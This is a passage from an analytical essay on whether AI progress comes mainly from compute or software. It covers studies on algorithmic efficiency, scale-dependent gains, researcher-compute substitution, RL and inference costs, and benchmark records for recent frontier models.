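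As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, more efficient use of the hardware 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they do not confirm his account. If he is right about hardware, the other three factors together contributed 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the 1.57-fold rate from the small training experiments and well below the estimates for frontier models.

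### The assumption that all developers have equally good software

Many of the fitted formulas assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this assumption can distort the result if the amount of compute a developer chooses to use is related to the quality of its algorithms, because the formula then mixes the effects of the two.

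Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability score. Over a year, frontier compute grows fivefold and the best score rises by 12 points. Compute accounts for 7 of those points and software for the other 5, which is equivalent to a 3.2-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a given score.

Now suppose an analyst estimates the value of compute by comparing two developers in the same year, one with ten times the compute of the other.

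| Software at the developer with more compute | Gap in score | Estimated software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points better | 15 points | 1.3× a year |
| Equally good | 10 points | 3.2× a year |
| 3 points worse | 7 points | 10× a year |

A rich developer may attract better researchers, which would make software progress look slower than it is. A developer with few chips may work harder on efficiency, which would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho accepts that the problem is serious for his 2024 study and says that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. At that pace, the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

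The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression reduce this problem. Their figures are 0.7 for progress shared by all developers and 0.79 for a tenfold increase in compute, so the shared progress was worth a 10^(0.7 / 0.79), or 7.7-fold, increase in compute. That is 3.6-fold a year if it took the 19 months between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or 2.3-fold a year if it took all 29 months covered by the data. These rates exclude gains that only some developers made. Software progress therefore appears to have been substantial but slower than the fivefold yearly growth in compute.

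### What researchers said about talent and compute

In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers that CSET published in 2023, respondents were more likely to name talent than compute as an important reason for their projects' success, a priority for extra funding and a limit on the projects they could choose. This supports the view that good ideas were scarcer than chips, at least for the typical researcher. But the survey covered the whole field, and most AI researchers do not train frontier models. Someone adapting an existing model may need only a few chips. A team developing a new frontier model may have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them.

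## Whether software progress depends on compute

Analysts who divide the growth of effective compute between compute and software treat the two as separate causes. That division is misleading if improving software requires more compute. In that case, developers' spending on chips also helped produce much of the progress that analysts credit to software, and a developer that stopped adding compute would improve its software more slowly.

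Software progress can depend on compute in two ways. Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so developers get their full benefit only by using more compute. Researchers also use compute to find new methods and check that they work. One kind of dependence doesn't imply the other. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves the most compute in large runs, yet in 2017 its inventors at Google trained their best version in three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips.

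### What small experiments can explain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that required compute halved every eight months, which compounds to an efficiency gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

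| Modern component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The AdamW training method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each training adjustment | Under 1.05× |

The savings from different improvements overlap. When the researchers put four old components back at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, much less than the 3.55-fold loss predicted from testing each one separately. An old component probably works worse in a modern network than it did among the other components of its time, so testing components one by one exaggerates the value of their replacements. The 1.33 figure is rough, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.

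The tested changes explained less than a 10-fold saving in small models, even counting the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues relied on published results for improvements that are hard to test at this size. These results suggest a saving of at most 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs and about 1.7-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Most common web datasets are within 3-fold of one another. They estimate that all the untested improvements together add less than another 10-fold, so small models gained less than 100-fold in total, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

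### Savings that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, whose savings grow with the amount of compute. The researchers looked for them by training LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

In the first version of the paper, a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP matched an LSTM that used 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the ratio was 26, according to Ho's post for Epoch AI's newsletter. In a revision from November 2026, the two ratios are 7.9 and 29.

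The scaling laws that the researchers fitted explain why the ratio rises. The exponent is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's training compute. Ten times the compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. Most other changes had no such effect. A Transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, and the choice of training method barely changed the slope.

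The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on a bigger network and to add training text slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the text should grow about as fast as the network, a rule known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the correction saves. It gives these results:

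| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's advice | Chinchilla's advice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3× |

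A university group training at 10²⁰ FLOP would have saved little from the discovery, while a company training at 10²³ FLOP could have cut its training bill by 86%. But a developer can get this saving only once, and only if it was following the 2020 advice.

With the two scale-dependent changes extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the revised paper accounts for a total saving of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes make up 88% of that total on a log scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, and the gap might come from better data or from many small inventions that the researchers did not include.

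The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection used in the experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, has about 9 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, the largest run in those experiments, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, needs about 7 billion, so OpenWebText was big enough. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs more than a hundred times what OpenWebText contains. Much of the work of collecting text from the whole web therefore helped only in large runs, where it was essential.

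### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments behind the first version used 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP (less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs), but its conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". If the Transformer's advantage keeps growing at the fitted rate for another five powers of ten, it rises from 29-fold to about 2,500-fold. Nearly all of the total therefore comes from compute levels at which the researchers trained no models.

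Small changes in the fit have large effects on the total. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. In the revision, they also made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold gain the paper set out to explain, but also totals that would leave most of the gain unexplained.

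The LSTM's slope is less reliable than the Transformer's because almost nobody has tried to find the best way to scale an LSTM, whereas thousands of engineers have spent years tuning Transformers. A better scaling method for LSTMs could narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages might have widened it. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs perform as well as Transformers near the start of a passage but worse later on.

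The direction of the result looks sound to me, because two scaling laws with clearly different slopes cannot give a constant ratio. I am less confident in its size.

 

A university group could afford a larger test, which would shorten the extrapolation from five or six powers of ten to about two. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10²¹ FLOP in about 700 hours, which costs roughly $1,700 at April's rental price of $2.40 an hour. A full comparison would cost many times that, because it needs many runs and LSTMs use these chips less efficiently.

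Scale-dependence fits recent progress less well than older progress. Ho thinks better data more easily explains the latest gains, which came without much growth in training compute. His best guess for software progress, tenfold a year, is also far above the extrapolated rate.

### Who gets the credit for a joint gain

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The new model uses 30 times the compute, and an LSTM would need 29 times more again to match it, or 870 times the original compute. The extra compute alone would have brought a 30-fold gain and the new design alone a 7.9-fold gain, for a combined gain of 237-fold. The remaining factor of 3.7 arises only when the developer makes both changes, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is larger at the higher level of compute.

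The split then depends on which cause an analyst adds first. The new design accounts for 29-fold, or 50% of the gain on a log scale, if compute is added first, but 7.9-fold, or 31%, if the design is added first. Adding the design first is closer to history, because the Transformer appeared in 2017, before most of the growth in language models' compute. That favours the spending view. But developers might never have paid for such large runs with only LSTMs, whose returns to extra compute are lower.

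Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of software progress depend on the older algorithm chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical except that each uses more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2-fold relative to ordinary Transformers. An analyst comparing them with LSTMs could therefore report rapid software progress in a year when nobody developed a new algorithm. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, concludes that apparent algorithmic progress may result from scaling up compute.

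### Compute as an input to research

Developers use far more compute for research than for training the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. It also cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

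Large runs matter in research because small ones can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work only at large scale. Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers who tested it then might have given up on the idea.

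But OpenAI may not have needed all those experiments, since a company that owns many chips can run experiments it could have done without. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight H100s. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year.

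Barnett's count treats all innovations alike, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer took little compute to test, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla rule. The compute used to test a successful idea also excludes what researchers used on failed ideas along the way.

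### Whether researchers can replace compute

If developers could not get more compute, they might hire more researchers to make better use of what they had. Economists measure how well this works by the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a developer that keeps its costs as low as possible,

σ = change in ln(compute per researcher) / change in ln(salary ÷ price of compute)

If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute. If it is near 0, extra researchers are of almost no use without more compute.

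Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other (σ) at leading AI developers. They found that the two were good substitutes when they counted compute in the ordinary way, but strong complements when they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support.

The same records can support both a high and a low estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Suppose salaries stay constant, the price of compute halves, and compute per researcher grows sixfold. This gives a σ of ln 6 / ln 2, or about 2.6. Now suppose that frontier runs also became six times as large. A frontier-size experiment then costs three times as much as before, yet each researcher still runs the same number of them. If σ is calculated from these experiments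 instead of raw compute, it is 0, because the tripled price did not reduce the number per researcher.

If people and compute start with equal weight and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2.6, ten times as many researchers with the same compute produce about 4.6 times as much research effort. If σ is 0, they produce no more than before. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. The right measure of compute probably depends on the work, since a small run may be enough to test a better data filter but not a method for keeping huge runs stable.

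AI systems make it harder to separate research labour from compute, because using them for research work takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that replaces engineers with AI agents makes its software progress more dependent on chips, even if its experiments need no more compute than before.

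So far, AI agents only partly replace people. Researchers at METR measured how much extra spending on agents sped up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The curve of agent progress against spending comes from a single run.

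### Algorithms that have to wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how scale-dependence could limit progress. The usual model is

C = A × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Their alternative is a deliberately extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms (A) help only until A reaches the level of compute (T). With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the developer then doubles its compute to 200, C rises to 40,000, because more of the existing algorithms become useful.

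In the extreme case, analysts could also mistake the effect of more compute for new ideas. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T². An analyst who uses the usual model calculates A as C / T, gets T, and reports that software is improving exactly as fast as compute is growing, even if no one invented anything that year. The measured effect is much smaller. By the fitted exponents, the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer grows as T^1.39 instead of T², so ten times the Transformer compute is equivalent to about 24 times the LSTM compute, not 100 times.

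Cunningham and colleagues say the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That claim is fair for the sizes the experiments covered, but too strong for frontier models.

They also raise an objection to their own model: researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because developers were building ever larger runs. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for a method that works best at today's size. A developer short of compute would not look for algorithms that need more, since it could neither use nor test them. If so, a long shortage would redirect research towards methods that get more from small runs, as happens to some extent in universities today, and software progress could continue.

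The history of small models partly supports this reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But faster chips also shorten training, and when Byrnes removed the effect of hardware from a similar fall in cost, only 1.9-fold a year remained. Software progress at a fixed, modest size has therefore been real, but probably slower than at the frontier.

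### What the answer means for automated research

The dispute also affects whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more compute. The main model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has progress feeding on itself if

return to research × boost to research from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They estimate the effect of software efficiency on capability at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress would then feed on itself if each extra ECI point made research at least about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up over a period in which its models gained 16 points, from which Cunningham and colleagues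 calculate a gain of about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is too high, so progress is probably not yet feeding on itself, although the effect seems to be growing.

The threshold changes a great deal with the rate of software progress. The table keeps their other assumptions and varies only that rate.

| Yearly software progress | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
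|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.37 | About 42% |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues' assumption) | 1.0 | About 15% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | About 7% |

At Ho's rate, even 9% would be enough. But if most software progress comes from scaling up compute, the first row is a better guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Ho thinks limited compute will probably prevent runaway progress, but notes that the limit may be weaker for improvements in data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against runaway progress, depending on the rest of the model.

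### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment could show whether good algorithms inherently need compute or whether researchers simply looked for the kind that do. Past data cannot, because compute was growing the whole time. The organisers would give similar research teams the same starting recipe, the same time and the same compute for experiments. They would randomly assign half the teams to minimise error in a final run of 10¹⁸ FLOP and the other half to minimise it in a final run of 10²² FLOP, then test every team's methods at both sizes.

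Suppose some teams looked only for algorithms that improve small training runs, while others looked for algorithms that improve large ones. If good algorithms inherently need a lot of compute, the small-run teams would find little. If researchers find what they look for, both groups would make similar gains at their own scale, and the large-run teams' methods would do worse in small runs.

The same experiment could measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other if some teams had twice as many researchers and others twice as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise these two inputs, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate the effect of a doubling, but few managers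 have experience that would tell them the effect of a hundredfold increase in research labour with the same number of chips.

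## Whether more compute still buys as much capability

Even if compute drives much of software progress, it may become a worse investment every year. Some people think this is already happening. They cite the scaling law, the disappointing debut of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 model, and the rising cost of running the models that followed it. Others disagree, because the best models have improved faster on benchmarks since 2024 than before.

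The answer depends largely on whether one measures returns per tenfold increase in compute or per dollar. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises by a fixed amount each time training compute grows tenfold. If that amount is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), moving from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one adds 8 points for an extra $90 million. The next 8 points cost an extra $900 million, and the 8 after that $9 billion, so the gain per extra dollar falls by 90% at every step. A developer may therefore decide that the next step is not worth its price even if the scaling law holds exactly.

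Each additional dollar therefore buys less improvement even when the scaling law holds, unless cheaper chips or better software compensate. It is unclear whether each tenfold increase in compute now adds less than it used to.

### What OpenAI got for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate about 19 times as large, which shows how little outsiders know about the model. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model. Those prices were 15 and 10 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024.

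GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11.4 points above the original GPT-4. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

A model can disappoint its developers even when it performs as well as the scaling law predicts. *Pre-training isn't dead* compared GPT-4.5 with a trend extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models. These models suited the test because Meta released them within eight months, which left little time for software to improve between them. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted for its compute.

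The ECI allows a similar check. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on about the same amount of text, so their training compute grew in proportion to their size. They have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and scored 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. Scores rose by about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute over the whole range, but at a rate of only 4.6 points between the two larger models. Returns may be falling, but the scores are too uncertain to tell. GPT-4.5's gain of 11.4 points exceeds both rates, although two years of better software also contributed. OpenAI seems to have got a normal improvement for its money, while reasoning models offered a larger one at the time for much less.

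### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

Developers turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which software rewards successful attempts at a problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this method uses compute very inefficiently. He has written a series of essays on what follows if AI progress needs exponentially more compute. Readers debated the essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

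*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, rose with RL compute in training and with inference compute per answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score about half as much, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3, the successor to o1, fits this estimate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

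Ord attributes the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, whereas in RL it may generate thousands of tokens before its answer is graded. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Developers still got a bargain, because they started with very little RL. The table extends Ord's example, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

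| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the cost of training, but the fourth multiplies it by 9.2. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected that companies could afford one more tenfold increase. He roughly estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which nobody could pay for.

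Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and he had to read the slopes from a few points. Researchers have also improved RL since then. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Ord's factor of 10,000 is sensitive to the slope and would fall to 100 if the slope doubled. The table doesn't depend on that factor, though. Whatever the slope, once RL makes up most of the training compute, scaling it further adds substantially to the total.

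### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

RL also teaches a model to use much longer reasoning, and the developer or customer pays for that reasoning every time the model runs. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the benefit of longer reasoning from the direct benefit of RL. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. Their difference in performance at equal answer length measures the direct benefit of RL. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers, which used up to 30 times as many tokens.

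| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of models, and the split doesn't count RL's role in making long answers useful. But they show that a buyer who wanted most of the improvement had to pay for it on every question.

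Charts can also make such gains look better than they are. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that a straight line on a logarithmic axis hides the exponential growth in cost, and that brute-force repeated attempts can produce a similar line. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred, without getting any better. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he says OpenAI's data provide little evidence either way.

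METR gives each model enough compute for its performance to stop improving, so its time horizons show what models can do on a generous budget. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to calculate what an agent costs per hour of the human work it replaces. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, but Ord had only a few models and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's were too high.

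*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that some of the extra spending is harmless because it goes to larger tasks. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a task for which a person would charge $100, and a better agent spends $40 on a task for which a person would charge $800. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but it is still 5% of the human price. Only a rise in that percentage would bring AI closer to being too expensive to use. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. Ord's hourly cost, which measures nearly the same thing, suggests the opposite, though the data are weak.

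The cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once a model has reached it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI, which estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. A customer who can wait a year therefore avoids most of the burden that Ord describes, but a developer trying to set the next record still bears it.

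### The record since September 2024

The best scores have not levelled off, as they should have if returns to compute had collapsed. Epoch AI fitted one line to the reasoning models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and another to the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. It also starts almost 5 points higher, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1.

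| Model | Release | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which did not sort models by type, found that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Reasoning may not have been the only cause, or the data may be too noisy to identify the month.

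The latest scores rule out a halt in progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came ten months after GPT-5 and scored 12.5 points higher, a rate of 15 points a year. Given the uncertainty in its score, the rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19. No model had beaten it by 1 September, the date of Epoch AI's data, but twelve weeks without a new record is little evidence of a halt, since o1's record stood for fifteen. On 5 November, Epoch AI still put the trend at 14 points a year.

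Measured progress has not yet slowed, and the best score rose by about 12 points in the eight months after Ord predicted the end of cheap RL. But he predicted rising costs, which neither the ECI nor METR's horizons measure, so capability can rise at a steady pace while developers pay more and more for each point.

### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute

GPT-5 came out five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12.4 points higher, yet it probably used less training compute. By *Rosetta Stone*'s measure, the frontier normally takes a year to improve this much. One estimate puts GPT-5's training compute at a fifth of Grok 4's, which would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, half the lower estimate for GPT-4.5.

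Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training, the stages after pretraining. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%, while tripling pretraining almost triples it. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training.

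OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models take longer to run through practice problems, the company had too few good problems, and competitors were catching up. If so, OpenAI made a cheaper improvement first, and GPT-5 is not evidence of whether more pretraining would have helped.

Other developers' models suggest how much reasoning raised scores. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points more than the one that doesn't. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 6.6 points more than V3, the model it was built from. If OpenAI gained as much, reasoning accounts for about half of the 12.4 points. It may account for more, since o1 scored 13 points more than the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier, but outsiders cannot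 be sure how closely those two models are related.

Better data probably explains some of the rest, but its effect is hard to separate from that of compute. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a larger model wrote training material for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, some of GPT-4.5's training compute also contributed to GPT-5, which partly resolves the puzzle.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate the gain. RL works best on problems whose answers software can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems. *Rosetta Stone* found an advantage on well-publicised benchmarks of under three months of progress. At 14 points a year, that is at most 3.5 points, or 28% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But the test compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so it could not detect a gain on checkable problems that fails to carry over to ordinary work.

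Of the three explanations, the move to post-training has the most direct support. Across developers, not just at OpenAI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. One of them, o3, scored 21 points higher than GPT-4. At the Llama rate of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, tripling the compute would have added about 4 points. The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models.

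### OpenAI's total compute kept growing

A company may use far more compute overall even as its final training runs shrink. OpenAI published the year-end power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI converted it into computing capacity by estimating which chips the company had. The last column gives the best ECI score of any OpenAI model released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Power | H100 equivalents | OpenAI's best ECI score |
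|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 155.1 |

Power roughly tripled each year, and newer chips did more work per watt, so computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Spending fits this estimate. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16 billion, according to press reports. Spread over an average of about a million H100 equivalents, that is about $1.74 per chip-hour, close to the market price in late 2025.

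By the end of 2025, OpenAI could have repeated the training of Grok 4, the largest known run, in about nine days by using all its chips at 40% of their peak speed. The size of GPT-5 therefore depended much more on how OpenAI chose to use its compute than on how much it had.

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. That spending was projected to be about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

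The apparent return on compute depends on which compute is counted. Returns seem to have soared if we count only final training runs, because OpenAI got a much better model with less compute. If we count total compute, a fourfold increase brought a gain of 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. That could be the start of a decline, but two intervals are too few to show a trend, and GPT-4's score alone is uncertain by several points. Total compute also includes serving customers, which does little to improve the next model. Research compute would be the fairest measure, but OpenAI has not published figures for it over time.

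### The missing figures for 2026

The compute used to train the newest models is even less certain. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. The estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold each year is therefore based mostly on older models, and no compute figures are available for the models that set ECI records in 2026.

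The table shows how much this matters for the 12.5 points the frontier gained between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. It uses the two rates from the Llama 3.1 models, which are only a rough guide to reasoning models.

| Growth in training compute | Share of gain at 8 points per tenfold | Share at 4.6 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 4× (about the old trend) | 39% | 22% |
| 10× | 64% | 37% |
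| 30× | 95% | 54% |

If training compute barely grew, the whole improvement came from other sources, and the returns to larger runs remain untested. If it grew 30-fold, larger runs could account for most of the improvement, and keeping up the pace would soon become very expensive.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that training compute would grow again after GPT-5, and that GPT-6 would probably need more of it than GPT-4.5. It based this on an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and on the fact that once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. In the preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord concludes from the same arithmetic that developers will instead rely on longer answers, which he expects to raise the cost of using AI by orders of magnitude.

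Developers could settle much of this by publishing the training compute of successive models and their scores at several fixed inference budgets. Rising scores at a fixed budget would mean that the models themselves were improving, and the training figures would show how much compute that improvement took. Ord wanted to make this comparison across generations of reasoning models, but public data don't separate the effect of more RL from the effects of other changes between releases.

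## What happened where compute was scarce

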